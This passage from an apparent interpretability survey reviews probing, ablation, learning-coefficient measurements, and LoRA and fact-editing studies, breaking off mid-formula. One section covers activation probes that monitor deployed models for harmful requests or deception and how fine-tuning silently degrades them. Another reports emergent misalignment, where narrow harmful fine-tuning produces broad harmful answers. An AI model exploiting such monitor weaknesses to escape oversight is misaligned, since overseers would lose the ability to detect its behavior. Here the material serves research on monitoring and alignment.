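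The original erasure method also removed too much. Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeated the experiment for dependencies and both part-of-speech properties. For dependencies and the 45-class part-of-speech property, removing random directions did more damage than removing the property, so the drop was not evidence that the model used the property. They also tried two more precise methods. Mean projection removes one direction per class, and *LEACE* (2023) derives a formula for removing linear information with as little change as possible. Erasing dependencies caused a drop of 15 points with mean projection and 7 with LEACE, compared with 87 in the original study, while the random controls caused drops of less than one point. The model therefore does use these properties, but much less than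 the original results implied.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not rerun the phrase-boundary test. Excessive removal is a smaller worry there, because even the original method did no damage.

### Variables the network represents but does not pass on

Darade and Thorat (2026), in *Represented Is Not Computed*, tested the difference between representation and use on a task with a known formula. They trained three ten-layer transformers to extract one digit of a number *N* written in base *B*. The digit's position *D* counts from zero on the right, and the answer is

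⌊*N*/*B*^*D*⌋ mod *B*,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and mod *B* means taking the remainder after division by *B*. With *N* = 255, *B* = 16 and *D* = 1, the quotient is about 15.9, which rounds down to 15, and the remainder is 15. On combinations of *N* and *B* that were not in the training data, the networks averaged 99.83% accuracy.

The formula suggests an algorithm that computes *B*^*D*, divides *N* by it, rounds down and takes the remainder. Linear probes on the residual stream found the result of each step.

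| Quantity | Best place to decode it | Variation the probe explained | Explained by *N*, *B* and *D* directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| *B*^*D* | Position of *D*, layer 0 | 100% | 25% |
| *N*/*B*^*D* | Position of *D*, layer 2 | 96% | 50% |
| The same, rounded down | Position of *D*, layer 2 | 96% | 50% |
| The answer | Output position, layer 9 | 94% | 33% |

It looks as if the network computes the quotient at the position of *D* and the output positions then read it from there. One reason to doubt this is that probes could also decode the intermediate quantities from untrained networks, sometimes almost as well.

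Darade and Thorat tested the idea by blocking attention from the output positions to the position of *D*. Blocking it in layers 4 to 9 left accuracy at 99.75%, while blocking it in layers 1 to 9 cut accuracy to 35%. The output positions therefore depended mostly on attention to that position before layer 4.

The researchers used activation patching to find out what the output positions read from the position of *D*. They replaced only the values passed along this route with values from a donor prompt. When the donor had a different *N* or *B*, the network always kept its original answer. When the donor had a different *D*, the network gave the donor's answer 99.84% of the time. If the route had carried the quotient, changing *N* or *B* should have changed the answer. The output positions therefore used *D* itself from this route, not *B*^*D*, the quotient or the rounded quotient.

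The patch left other routes from *N* and *B* intact, so it could have missed a redundant copy of their information, much as a single ablation can miss a backup head. Another result makes a redundant copy less likely. Darade and Thorat searched for a small set of attention connections that could do the task, and kept about a fifth of all the connections. None of those kept led from *N* or *B* to the position of *D*, yet the reduced networks still averaged 93.4% accuracy. The study did not analyze the computation at the output positions, where the full networks may still compute the quotient. Darade and Thorat consider the probes useful for suggesting a hypothesis worth testing.

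*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) reports a similar gap in small networks that match nested brackets. Probes could decode how deeply a bracket was nested, but removing that information from the residual stream had almost no effect. Blocking attention to the matching bracket lowered accuracy on distant pairs by 97 percentage points. However, removing the directions the probes had found from the vectors that determine attention greatly reduced attention to the matching bracket, so the network may use some of the decodable information to direct attention.

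*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) adds some evidence from a larger model, Gemma-2-9B, by breaking down a True/False probe into features. Ablating features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behavior changed up to 27% of outputs, compared with 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1% for random features.

### Monitoring a fixed model

For some purposes, it doesn't matter whether the model uses the information a probe finds. Developers increasingly use probes to flag harmful requests or deception in deployed models, and these probes only have to predict the label reliably on the inputs they will receive. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, notes that such probes take less compute than running a second model as a guard, and can read internal states before the model produces any text.

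Information that a model doesn't use can be especially useful to us. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) trained a probe on cases where a model had given the wrong answer. The probe recovered the right answer from the final layer 73.9% of the time. This probe would be misleading as an account of how the model reached its answers, but it could help catch mistakes.

If the weights are fixed, the same text always produces the same activations, so a probe's reading of that text won't change. The probe's accuracy can still fall if users start sending different kinds of text, as in Garg's experiment.

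Fine-tuning removes the guarantee because it can change the layers before the probe. Duan trained probes for four safety-related properties on two chat models, updated the models, and tested the same probes again. Below, a "large drop" means the ROC-AUC fell by at least 0.05, and "unusable" means it ended below 0.70.

| Update | Large drop | Unusable |
|---|---|---|
| Rounding the weights to lower precision | 1.9% | 0% |
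| Fine-tuning with small added matrices (LoRA) | 43.3% | 13.75% |
| LoRA on a model with rounded weights | 53.8% | 13.75% |

Probes for personal information had a large drop in 57% of tests, compared with 8% for probes related to refusals. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) also found that probes became less accurate after fine-tuning on refusals, while rounding alone caused no comparable decline.

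The information usually remained in the model after fine-tuning. New probes that Duan trained on the updated models recovered a median of 98% of the lost performance, so fine-tuning had mostly changed the directions that encoded the properties. Duan could also repair the old probes without new labels by running the same prompts through both versions of a model and fitting a map from the new activations back to the old ones. This worked in all 111 cases that needed repair.

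*Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026) reports that probes on models still in training fell to near chance within 1,500 more training steps, and recommends recalibrating the probes regularly.

A probe can also stay accurate while missing a change in the model's behavior. If fine-tuning changes only the layers after the probe, its readings on the same text stay the same, even if the model now responds to that text differently. A probe for harmful requests would still detect them, but its readings would not show that the model had stopped refusing them.

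## What does a component's complexity mean when all other weights are frozen?

Ablation and patching replace a component's output, and probing reads it. Researchers can also measure a component's complexity by shifting its weights and recording how quickly the model's loss rises. If almost any shift raises the loss, the training data constrain the component tightly, whereas a component that can be shifted in many ways without changing the loss is simpler than its number of weights suggests. These measurements usually keep every other weight at its trained value, so, like single ablations, they depend on the rest of the network.

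### The volume of low-loss weight settings

The measure comes from singular learning theory, a branch of statistics for models in which many different weight settings give the same predictions. Take all the weight settings near the trained ones whose loss is within ε of the trained loss. As ε shrinks, the volume of this region shrinks roughly as ε^λ. The exponent λ is the **local learning coefficient**. Wang and Murfet (2026), in *Patterning*, give an equivalent definition,

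λ = −log₂ [volume at ε/2 ÷ volume at ε], in the limit of small ε,

which is the number of bits needed to specify a setting whose excess loss is half as large.

If a single weight *w* has the loss *w*², the region where the loss is at most ε runs from −√ε to √ε. Halving ε divides the region's length by √2, so λ is 1/2. Each additional weight that contributes a quadratic term to the loss adds another 1/2. A weight whose loss rises only as *w*⁴ adds 1/4, and a weight with no effect on the loss adds nothing. A low coefficient therefore means that the weights can vary widely with little effect on the loss.

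Nobody can measure this volume directly in a network with millions of weights. Researchers instead start at the trained weights and take a random walk that combines small steps toward lower loss, noise and a pull back toward the start. They multiply the average rise in loss along the walk by a constant to estimate λ.

### Varying one head at a time

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient*, adapted the measure to single components. They split the weights into those of the component, *v*, and all the others, *u*. They fix *u* at its trained value *u*\* and measure the volume over *v* alone:

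volume(ε) = the volume of settings *v* near *v*\* for which |loss(*u*\*, *v*) − loss(*u*\*, *v*\*)| < ε.

The exponent of this volume is the weight-refined coefficient. To estimate it, they let the random walk move only the component's weights.

The researchers tracked each head's coefficient while training a two-layer transformer without MLPs. The curves were similar at first and then diverged. When a standard clustering algorithm grouped the curves by shape, the groups matched the types of head that the researchers had identified by other means: previous-token heads, current-token heads, induction heads and *multigram heads*, which help predict common sequences of three or four tokens. In the second layer, heads that follow a simple rule, such as induction or matching brackets, ended with low coefficients, while heads that had memorized more multigrams ended with higher ones.

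The coefficient also depends on the text used to measure the loss. The two induction heads had nearly identical coefficients on general text, but on computer code one head's coefficient was clearly higher. Ablating that head harmed predictions involving punctuation and special characters most, as one would expect of a head specialized for code.

Wang, Hoogland and colleagues needed the whole training history to group the heads confidently, because the heads' final values alone were not enough. Their method also assumes that the weights are at a minimum of the loss, which is unlikely in the middle of training. The researchers trust the order of the estimates more than the values themselves.

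The frozen part of the network differs at every checkpoint. One second-layer head in this model matches brackets, and path patching showed that during training it came to rely on first-layer heads when the brackets are nested. Its coefficient therefore describes its weights without that contribution early in training and with it late in training.

### Susceptibilities

Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, ask how a component's freedom would change if the training data shifted slightly, for example toward more code. For a component *C* they define

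φ_C(*w*) = δ(*u* − *u*\*) × [*L*(*w*) − *L*(*w*\*)],

where *L* is the average loss. The delta function δ is zero unless all the weights outside *C* have their trained values, so it freezes the rest of the network. The *susceptibility* of *C* is the rate at which the average of φ_C changes as the data shift. No retraining is needed, because it equals minus the covariance between φ_C and the change in loss that the shift causes at each weight setting.

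The shift can be toward a single token in its context. Once the average over tokens is subtracted, a negative susceptibility means that when changes to *C* raise the overall loss, they also tend to make this token less likely. Baker and colleagues take this as a sign that the component normally helps predict the token. A positive value suggests that the component makes the token harder to predict.

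They computed these values for every head of a two-layer transformer with 3 million parameters, on tokens from many kinds of text, and used principal component analysis to look for shared patterns. The strongest pattern was nearly uniform across heads and explained 95% of the variation in the first layer and 99% in the second. The next pattern explained only 1.8% and 0.4%, respectively, but it separated the two induction heads, and the three first-layer heads that supply them, from all the others. The same separation appeared in all four networks they trained independently. So varying one head at a time can still reveal which heads work together.

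The estimate keeps the rest of the network frozen for only some of its averages. Computing a covariance requires the average of the product of two quantities and the average of each quantity. Baker and colleagues vary only the component's weights when computing the averages that involve φ_C, but vary all the weights when computing the average change in the token's loss. This average is the same for every head, so it might account for part of the uniform pattern that they interpret as a sign that the model has learned where words begin and end.

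### When the parts do not add up

With two weights, we can compare the frozen scores with the joint score exactly. Suppose the weights belong to different components, and let *u* and *v* be the weights' distances from their trained values.

| Loss | *u* alone, *v* frozen | *v* alone, *u* frozen | Sum | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *u*² + *v*² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| (*u* + *v*)² | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1 | 1/2 |
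| *u*²*v*² | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/2 |
| (*v* + *u*²)² | 1/4 | 1/2 | 3/4 | 1/2 |

In the first row, the weights do separate jobs and their scores can be added. In the second, only the sum of the weights matters. If either weight is frozen, changing the other raises the loss. But if both can vary, an opposite change in *v* can cancel any change in *u*, so the low-loss region is a strip along the line *v* = −*u*. The data impose only one constraint, and adding the frozen scores counts it twice.

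The third row shows the opposite error. With *v* frozen at zero, the loss is zero for any value of *u*, and the same holds with *u* and *v* swapped. Each weight looks irrelevant, but moving both raises the loss. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, derive this case from *a* + *b* − *ab* at *a* = *b* = 1. This function is a smooth version of the maximum in the earlier examples, and its squared error is exactly *u*²*v*². A frozen score misses a component with a perfect duplicate, just as a single ablation does.

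The last row shows that freezing can also change how the loss rises. When both weights can vary, the loss is quadratic in *v* + *u*². With *v* frozen at zero, the loss becomes *u*⁴, so *u*'s score is 1/4.

The coefficient doesn't measure the size of an effect. Ji and colleagues give the example of an output equal to *s* times a weight whose trained value is 1. Setting the weight to zero can do little damage or a lot, depending on *s*, but the coefficient is always 1/2. For the same reason, it can't distinguish the product *a* × *b* from the average (*a* + *b*)/2. Near *a* = *b* = 1, the coefficient is 1/2 for each input and 1/2 for the pair in both cases, although removing one input reduces the product to zero but only halves the average.

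### Frozen weights and weights that readjust

Partial compensation between weights is likely to be more common than perfect cancellation. Suppose the loss near the trained weights is

*K* = ½(*u*² + 1.8*uv* + *v*²),

which has the curvature matrix [[1, 0.9], [0.9, 1]]. If *v* is frozen at zero, *K* = ½*u*² and the curvature for *u* is 1. If *v* can readjust, its best response is −0.9*u*. Substituting this gives

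*K* = ½(1 − 1.62 + 0.81)*u*² = ½ × 0.19*u*²,

so the curvature falls to 0.19. For larger components *A* and *B*, the same calculation replaces the block *H*_AA of the curvature matrix by *H*_AA − *H*_AB *H*_BB⁻¹ *H*_BA, a formula known as the Schur complement.

The curvature also determines how widely the weight can vary. If we draw weight settings with probability proportional to e^(−*K*), *u* has a variance of 1 when *v* is frozen. When *v* also varies, the variance of *u* is 1/0.19, or about 5.3. These are the conditional and marginal variances of *u*, and freezing *v* makes *u* look more than five times as constrained.

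The local learning coefficient does not register this difference. Both directions still have some curvature, so each weight scores 1/2 and the pair scores 1, as if they were independent. Estimates at a finite scale do register it. Let *F* be the curvature matrix, *r* the typical distance the weights may move and τ the strength with which the sampling avoids high loss. With *A* = τ*r*²*F*, and with *A*_jj as the block of *A* that belongs to component *j*, the formulas of Ji and colleagues for a quadratic loss are

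joint estimate = ½ tr[*A*(*I* + *A*)⁻¹]

frozen estimate for component *j* = ½ tr[*A*_jj(*I* + *A*_jj)⁻¹],

where *I* is the identity matrix and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. They prove that the joint estimate can never exceed the sum of the frozen ones, and that the two are equal if the components are uncoupled. When τ*r*² = 1, each weight in the example scores 0.25, for a total of 0.50, while the joint estimate is 0.37.

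For a quadratic loss, estimates made with the other weights frozen can therefore overcount complexity but never undercount it. Undercounting, as with *u*²*v*², happens only when the loss has no curvature in the relevant directions, so measuring curvature more precisely would not reveal it.

An alternative to freezing the other weights is to vary all the weights at once. In *The Loss Kernel*, Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025) do this near the trained values and measure the covariance between the losses on two inputs, which is how strongly they rise and fall together. If two tasks depend on separate sets of weights, the covariance between an input from one and an input from the other should be zero. In a small transformer trained on both modular addition and modular division, the covariances between the two tasks clustered narrowly around zero. This method shows which inputs share weights, but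 not where those weights are.

### Curvature and causal effect in Pythia-1B

If a component contributes more to a task, its weights should be more tightly constrained and removing it should hurt performance more. Ji and colleagues tested this on all 144 components of Pythia-1B (128 heads and 16 MLPs) at 154 training checkpoints. The task was to predict the next closing bracket in strings such as "( [ ] )". They had first identified a circuit of 26 components for the task using only interventions.

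Curvature here is how fast the model's predictions change when one component's weights are moved by small random amounts and all other weights stay fixed. The component's causal effect is how much zero ablation changes the predictions. Changes in the two quantities from one checkpoint to the next had a median partial rank correlation of 0.51, after adjusting for the model's loss, the size of its weights and the training step. The correlation was positive for 97% of the components.

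However, most of this association is not specific to individual components. When Ji and colleagues compared each component's curvature with the median causal effect across the model, the correlation was almost unchanged.

| Measure, with other weights frozen | Correlation with the component's own causal effect | Correlation with the median causal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.50 |
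| Number of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.12 |

Total curvature mainly follows a trend that the whole model shares. The third measure is specific to the component, but its high correlation with causal effect is not surprising, because scaling an output down slightly is already a small ablation. The second measure, a count of the directions that the data constrains, is the closest to a local learning coefficient and is also fairly specific. But for the 26 circuit components, its correlation with their own causal effect was only 0.09. As these components became more important, their effects grew mostly along directions that the data already constrained, and the count does not measure that growth.

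The number of constrained directions also depends on the curvature threshold. It kept growing as Ji and colleagues lowered the threshold, so it gave no single value that could serve as the component's coefficient.

Curvature matched causal effect better on the task where the researchers had found the circuit. In the final model, the rank correlation between a curvature-based estimate and the effect of ablation was 0.64 on that task, which used artificial bracket strings, but 0.16 for brackets in natural text. The correlations also depended on how the researchers scaled the weights, rising to 0.86 and 0.56 when they perturbed every weight by the same absolute amount.

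The effect of ablating two components together is harder to predict from the curvature. For 43 pairs of components in the circuit, Ji and colleagues measured an interaction curvature, the part of the response to scaling both outputs together that neither output can produce alone. They compared it over training with the difference between the effect of ablating both components and the sum of the effects of ablating each one alone. The median correlation was weak but consistent, at 0.14 to 0.16 on three independent sets of inputs, compared with 0.05 for matched control pairs.

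### Small changes and complete removal

The two kinds of measurement treat redundancy differently, as the eight heads in the first layer of Pythia-1B show. The ablation columns show how much the logit of the correct closing bracket falls relative to that of an incorrect one.

| Training step | Sum of frozen estimates | Joint estimate | Sum of single ablations | All eight ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
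| 8,000 | 1.09 | 1.07 | −0.08 | 1.38 |
| 32,000 | 1.84 | 1.80 | 0.08 | 2.80 |
| 143,000 | 4.14 | 3.90 | 1.33 | 1.56 |

At step 32,000, removing any one head had little effect, but removing all eight did great damage. The frozen estimates were still within about 2% of the joint estimate, a gap that could be sampling error. By the end of training, the effects of removing each head alone nearly added up to the effect of removing all eight, yet the gap between the frozen and joint estimates was at its largest, 5.8%. The estimates measure how small changes to the weights interact, whereas ablation measures the effect of removing whole outputs, so agreement between frozen and joint estimates is not evidence that a group lacks backups.

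The weights also have to stay close to their trained values for the estimates to be local. Ji and colleagues accepted only changes that left the model's predictions almost intact. They also tried the usual random walk on Pythia-1B with standard settings, and it moved the weights by roughly three to seven times their typical size. None of the walks ended in the region where the predictions were preserved. In an earlier sweep with other settings, a walk over the full model raised the loss on closing brackets from 1.4 to 10.6. Scores from such walks measure how the model responds to severe damage, even when only one component is damaged. This doesn't invalidate the two-layer transformer results, which used different settings, but researchers need to check how far the weights move in each new model.

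### Whose weights change the score?

A component's frozen score can change during training even if its own weights do not. To measure how much of the change comes from other weights, Ji and colleagues built hybrid models that combine some weights from one checkpoint with the rest from a later one. They grouped the weights into the component's own, those in earlier layers, and the remainder, mostly in later layers. They used Shapley values to divide each change in total curvature among the three groups.

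The component's own weights accounted for 21% of the change, earlier layers for 35%, and the remainder for 44%. Late in training, the curvature of most components rose, and earlier layers accounted for slightly more than the entire rise. The changes in the component's own weights would have lowered its curvature by themselves.

A component's curve can therefore rise even if the component is not learning anything, because earlier layers may be sending it larger or more informative signals, or later layers may have started to rely on its output more. The hybrids separate these explanations only roughly, because combining weights from checkpoints thousands of steps apart produces a mismatched network.

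### Resetting one layer to its initial weights

In *Are All Layers Created Equal?* (2019), Zhang, Bengio and Singer reset one layer of a trained network to the weights it had before training and kept the trained weights in all the other layers. Resetting some layers did little harm, but resetting others, which they called critical, reduced the network to chance performance.

Chatterji, Neyshabur and Sedghi developed this into a graded measure in *The Intriguing Role of Module Criticality in the Generalization of Deep Networks* (2019). It depends on the shape of the low-loss valley connecting a module's initial weights to its trained ones, again with the other modules held at their trained values. They found the measure helped explain why some architectures perform better on new data than others.

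If resetting one layer does no harm, the finished network does not need what that layer learned. The layer's training may still have been useful, because the other layers developed while it was changing. Resetting several such layers together may also do harm, since they may be redundant with one another.

### Uses of a frozen score

Freezing the other weights is the right choice when an engineer edits or rounds the weights of one head in a deployed model and does not retrain the rest. In the two-weight example, the curvature of 1 then predicts the damage correctly, and 0.19 would understate it. The lower figure applies only if the other weights can adjust afterward, for instance through further training.

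Frozen scores are less reliable for changes to many components at once. In the same example, moving both weights by 1 in the same direction raises the loss by 1.9, while moving them by 1 in opposite directions raises it by 0.1. Adding up the frozen predictions would give an increase of 1 in both cases.

The scores are also useful for screening. They require a choice of scale but no replacement value. Researchers can compute them automatically for every component and checkpoint, then use interventions to investigate the unusual ones. This worked for the induction head that Wang, Hoogland and colleagues suspected was specialized for code.

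Wang and Murfet used susceptibilities to influence training. They took the pattern that separates the induction circuit from the other heads and reweighted the matching tokens in the training data. The circuit formed earlier when the tokens it helps predict got more weight, and later or not at all when they got less. Susceptibilities computed with the other weights frozen had therefore identified data that matter to the circuit, even though the whole network could change during the new training runs.

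## Does fine-tuning one component show where a behavior lives?

Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on new data. Like the complexity scores, it can keep most of the network frozen, but it adjusts the remaining weights toward a goal. If training one small part gives the model a new behavior, the behavior is not necessarily located in that part.

### Low-rank adaptation

Methods that train only a small part of a model, or a small addition to it, are called parameter-efficient fine-tuning. The most widely used is low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues introduced in *LoRA* (2021). It freezes a weight matrix *W* with *d* rows and *k* columns and uses

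*W* + *BA*

in its place, where *B* has *d* rows and *r* columns, *A* has *r* rows and *k* columns, and the rank *r* is small. An input *x* then produces *Wx* + *BAx*. *B* starts at zero, so the model is unchanged when training begins. The added pair of matrices is called an adapter.

Training *W* directly adjusts *d* × *k* numbers, while training the adapter adjusts only *r*(*d* + *k*). In GPT-3, a square attention matrix of width 12,288 has about 151 million weights. A rank-4 adapter has 4 × (12,288 + 12,288) = 98,304, or about 0.07% as many. A rank-1 adapter has 24,576 and can only add multiples of a single vector to the matrix's output, though the multiple depends on the input.

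Hu and colleagues placed adapters only on attention matrices for simplicity and to save parameters, not because they had located any ability there. Training only a few parameters doesn't imply that a behavior lives in a small part of the network either. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026), Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on school math problems by training 13 parameters with reinforcement learning. *How Low Can You Go* (2026) describes a version of this method in which all the adapted matrices share the same few parameters, so training them changes the whole network at once.

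### Two weights and one target

A network with two weights shows what is wrong with the tempting conclusion. Let

*y* = *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*,

with both weights at 1, so that *y* = *x*. We want the network to output 2*x* instead. If we freeze *w*₂ and train *w*₁, it goes to 2 and the network succeeds. If we freeze *w*₁ and train *w*₂, the same thing happens. By the tempting inference, doubling lives only in *w*₁ and also only in *w*₂. But the network didn't double anything before training, and each weight was equally able to make it do so.

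Fine-tuning a component can produce a behavior even if that component did nothing before training. If we add a third weight to get *y* = *w*₂*w*₁*x* + *w*₃*x*, with *w*₂*w*₁ = 1 and *w*₃ = 0, then ablating *w*₃ changes nothing, but training it alone from 0 to 1 also gives 2*x*.

Success therefore shows that a part can steer the output, given the rest of the network. Failure also depends on the rest of the network. If *w*₂ were frozen at 0 in the two-weight network, no value of *w*₁ would produce 2*x*.

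### Tracing a fact and editing it

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the inference on facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters and 28 layers. They compared two measurements at each layer for each of 652 facts that the model could complete correctly.

The first was causal tracing, a form of denoising that starts by adding random noise to the subject of the prompt, which lowers the probability of the right answer. They then restored the clean MLP outputs in five neighboring layers at one token. The tracing effect is the share of the drop in probability that this recovers. For each layer, they used the largest effect at any token.

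The second was the success of an edit. They used ROME, a method that makes a rank-1 change to one MLP matrix so that the model gives a chosen false answer, such as that the Autonomous University of Madrid is in Sweden. They scored each edit by the rise in the false answer's probability, as a fraction of the largest possible rise. ROME's developers had chosen to edit layer 6 of GPT-J because average tracing effects were largest in the early layers. But for many individual facts, the effect peaked elsewhere, including layers 16 to 20.

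Edits were not more successful where tracing found the stored fact, although they should be if an edit works by replacing that fact. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative at layer 6 (−0.13) and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success. The tracing effect alone explained 1.6%, and adding it to the choice of layer raised the total only to 94.8%.

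ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation within a layer for tracing to predict. This can't fully account for tracing's weak predictions, because success on paraphrased prompts varied more and tracing still added only 2.4 percentage points to what the choice of layer explained.

Hase and colleagues then tried to make editing more like tracing. They devised four more editing problems and repeated the comparison with three other methods, including ordinary fine-tuning of one MLP layer or five neighboring ones, with a limit on how much each weight could change. The table shows how much of the variation in editing success each factor explained when they fine-tuned a single layer.

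| Goal of the edit | Choice of layer | Tracing effect | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give a chosen false answer | 75.6% | 6.2% | 75.8% |
| Give the answer that the noised prompt produced | 6.7% | 0% | 6.7% |
| Make the true answer less likely | 64.3% | 2.8% | 64.6% |
| Make the true answer more likely | 38.3% | 1.4% | 39.3% |
| Give the true answer despite noise on the subject | 69.7% | 10.4% | 72.4% |

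The last problem is the closest to tracing, since both start from a noised subject and try to recover the true answer. Tracing helped most there, but it added only 2.7 points, or 3.2 when they fine-tuned five layers. The main result also held in GPT-2 XL, on a second dataset, when they located facts by setting activations to zero, and even for the 74 facts whose tracing effects were concentrated in a few layers.

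Hase and colleagues conclude that tracing shows which activations carry information about a fact during a run, while editing shows where a change to the weights can best alter the answer. They suggest that an edit in one layer can override information that the model gathers in others. They find this somewhat puzzling because later layers depend on the right input from earlier ones, so it should matter where information enters the residual stream. They still consider tracing useful, because it helped reveal the role of MLPs at the last token of the subject, and ROME works better on average when it edits the representation at that token.

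### Later work on fact editing

*Golden Layers and Where to Find Them* (2026) cites follow-up work that found the same weak relation in more models, and proposes using gradients to choose layers instead. The relation may be weak partly because tracing doesn't give one stable location for a fact. In *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026), the fact that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris traced to layer 16, 12 or 20, depending on how the prompt was worded. *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) traced rules in GPT-J and found that formulas and verbal descriptions of a rule peaked in layers 2 to 4, while specific instances peaked in layers 13 to 15.

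Some results are more favorable to tracing. *Localizing and Editing Knowledge in Large Audio-Language Models* (2026) found that edits worked better at layers and word positions with larger tracing effects. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied two models that don't generate text strictly from left to right. The correlation between tracing effects and editing success across layers was 0.98 in one model and 0.33 in the other. In the second model, edits still worked well in later layers, where the tracing effects had faded. Gradient scores and ablations agreed with tracing in both models, so the weak correlation wasn't due to a faulty tracing method. *Towards Localized and Disentangled Knowledge Editing for Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) found that, on its main measure, edits succeeded only slightly more often in layers chosen by tracing (95.2%) than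 in the last three layers (94.8%).

These results are compatible with those of Hase and colleagues, who mainly tested whether tracing a particular fact helps to edit it. On average, a range of layers can both have large tracing effects and be good for editing, even if tracing an individual fact gives no further guidance on where to edit it. *Moir* (2026), for instance, still uses average tracing effects to choose which layers to edit.

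### Training randomly chosen heads

An edit can fail because the location is wrong or because the edit itself is poor. Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, separated these two causes by training the best edit they could find at each location. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 attention heads, and began with the 16 heads whose activations best let a probe tell true answers from false ones.

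Pushing the outputs of the selected heads along the direction that separates true from false answers made the model more truthful, while doing the same at 16 random heads often had no noticeable effect. Wang and Veitch then replaced this push with rank-1 adapters, trained to favor truthful answers and restricted to either the selected heads or a random set. Adapters on the selected heads did about as well as unrestricted ones, but so did adapters on many of the random sets.

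They then trained 24 randomly chosen heads one at a time. Five matched the unrestricted adapters, and none of those five had high probe accuracy. The other 19 did worse, so location still mattered, but truthfulness did not have to be in any single place. The probe-selected heads kept a slight advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probabilities the model gives to fixed answers rather than what it writes.

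### Comparing adapter placements

Engineers have compared adapter placements to get good results from few parameters. *PLoP* (2025) describes earlier studies that disagreed about whether attention or MLP layers were the better place for adapters. *LoRA Without Regret* (2025) found that adapters on MLPs alone reached the same loss as adapters on both. Adapters on attention alone did worse in its experiments, even when a higher rank gave them as many parameters as the MLP adapters.

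*LoRA is All You Need for Safety Alignment of Reasoning LLMs* (2025) also found that adapters on the MLPs alone were enough to train models to refuse harmful requests without losing reasoning ability. Within the MLPs, training only the up-projection, which feeds the neurons, worked well, but training only the down-projection, which writes the neurons' output to the residual stream, worked noticeably worse.

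In *Rethinking Adapter Placement*, Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) nevertheless got their best results from an adapter on a single down-projection. They chose that projection by estimating how strong a gradient an adapter at each location would receive at the start of training. The table gives average scores on seven benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The first row is the average of the scores they report for the untuned model.

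| Where the adapters were | Average score |
|---|---|
| Nowhere | 60.0 |
| Down-projection, layer 1 | 63.0 |
| Attention value matrix, layer 0 | 61.0 |
| Attention value matrix, layer 9 | 57.4 |
| Attention output matrix, layer 11 | 55.8 |
| All attention matrices | 60.2 |
| All MLP matrices | 60.1 |

Placement affects the result, but this is poor evidence that the abilities are located in layer 1. Much of the difference comes from one benchmark, TruthfulQA, where the untuned model scored 50.4. Training all attention matrices lowered this to 44.2 and training all MLP matrices lowered it to 39.7, while the single adapter raised it to 56.9. A placement may therefore score well partly because it does less damage to what the model could already do. Zhang and colleagues also found that the same module worked best for instruction following, math, coding and conversation. A module that is best for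 all four is more likely to be a convenient place to control the model than the place where any one of those skills is located.

An adapter's effect can also travel through frozen components. *Mechanistic Insights into LoRA* (2026) placed adapters only on the matrices that produce attention queries, keys and values, then measured how much of the change in the model's predictions passed through each kind of block. The MLPs, whose weights were frozen, accounted for 58.4% of it.

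### Small adapters with broad effects

A small adapter can have a large effect if it uses abilities the model already has. In *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned one version of Gemma 3 12B to choose the risky option in various scenarios and another to choose the safe one. They tested whether each model would describe itself as risky or cautious. An adapter on one MLP matrix in a single layer worked as well as adapters on the MLPs of every layer. This held for roughly any layer from 20 to 30.

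The single adapter added almost the same direction to the residual stream whatever the text was about. The researchers could even discard the adapter and train one fixed vector to add instead. Their explanation is that the model already represents riskiness and uses that representation in many situations, so a constant push toward it changes all of them. The adapter's weights contain only the push, while the knowledge of what counts as risky is elsewhere in the network.

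But training in different places doesn't always give the same behavior. In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of a code-named function, such as 3*x* + 2, and later had to describe the function. Models with an adapter in one early or middle layer could often do this, but those with adapters in every layer almost never could, probably because they had overfitted the training examples. Even in the same layer, training with different random seeds produced vectors that pointed in quite different directions.

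A more worrying broad change is emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material, such as bad financial advice, makes a model give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, produced it in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct with a single rank-1 adapter and also with rank-32 adapters on all the usual matrices. The effect is fragile. In their experiments, how easily it could be reversed and brought back depended on superficial features of the data, such as answer length. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open models. But where it does occur, one small adapter can be enough to cause it, and the adapter doesn't have to be in one particular place.

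*BLOCK-EM* (2026) shows how a model can reach the same behavior by another route. The researchers blocked a set of features in layer 20 that carried the misalignment, and continued the harmful fine-tuning. With enough training, the misalignment returned, even when they froze every layer after layer 20. The layers up to layer 20 had therefore probably learned other directions with the same effect.

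### Grafting a learned skill

The best case for localization comes from experiments that train the whole model and only afterward look for where the change is. Panigrahi, Saunshi and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Specific Skill Localization in Fine-tuned Language Models*, fine-tuned RoBERTa-base on 13 language tasks, such as judging the sentiment of a review. They then copied a few of the fine-tuned weights into the original model:

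grafted weights = original weights + *γ* × (fine-tuned weights − original weights),

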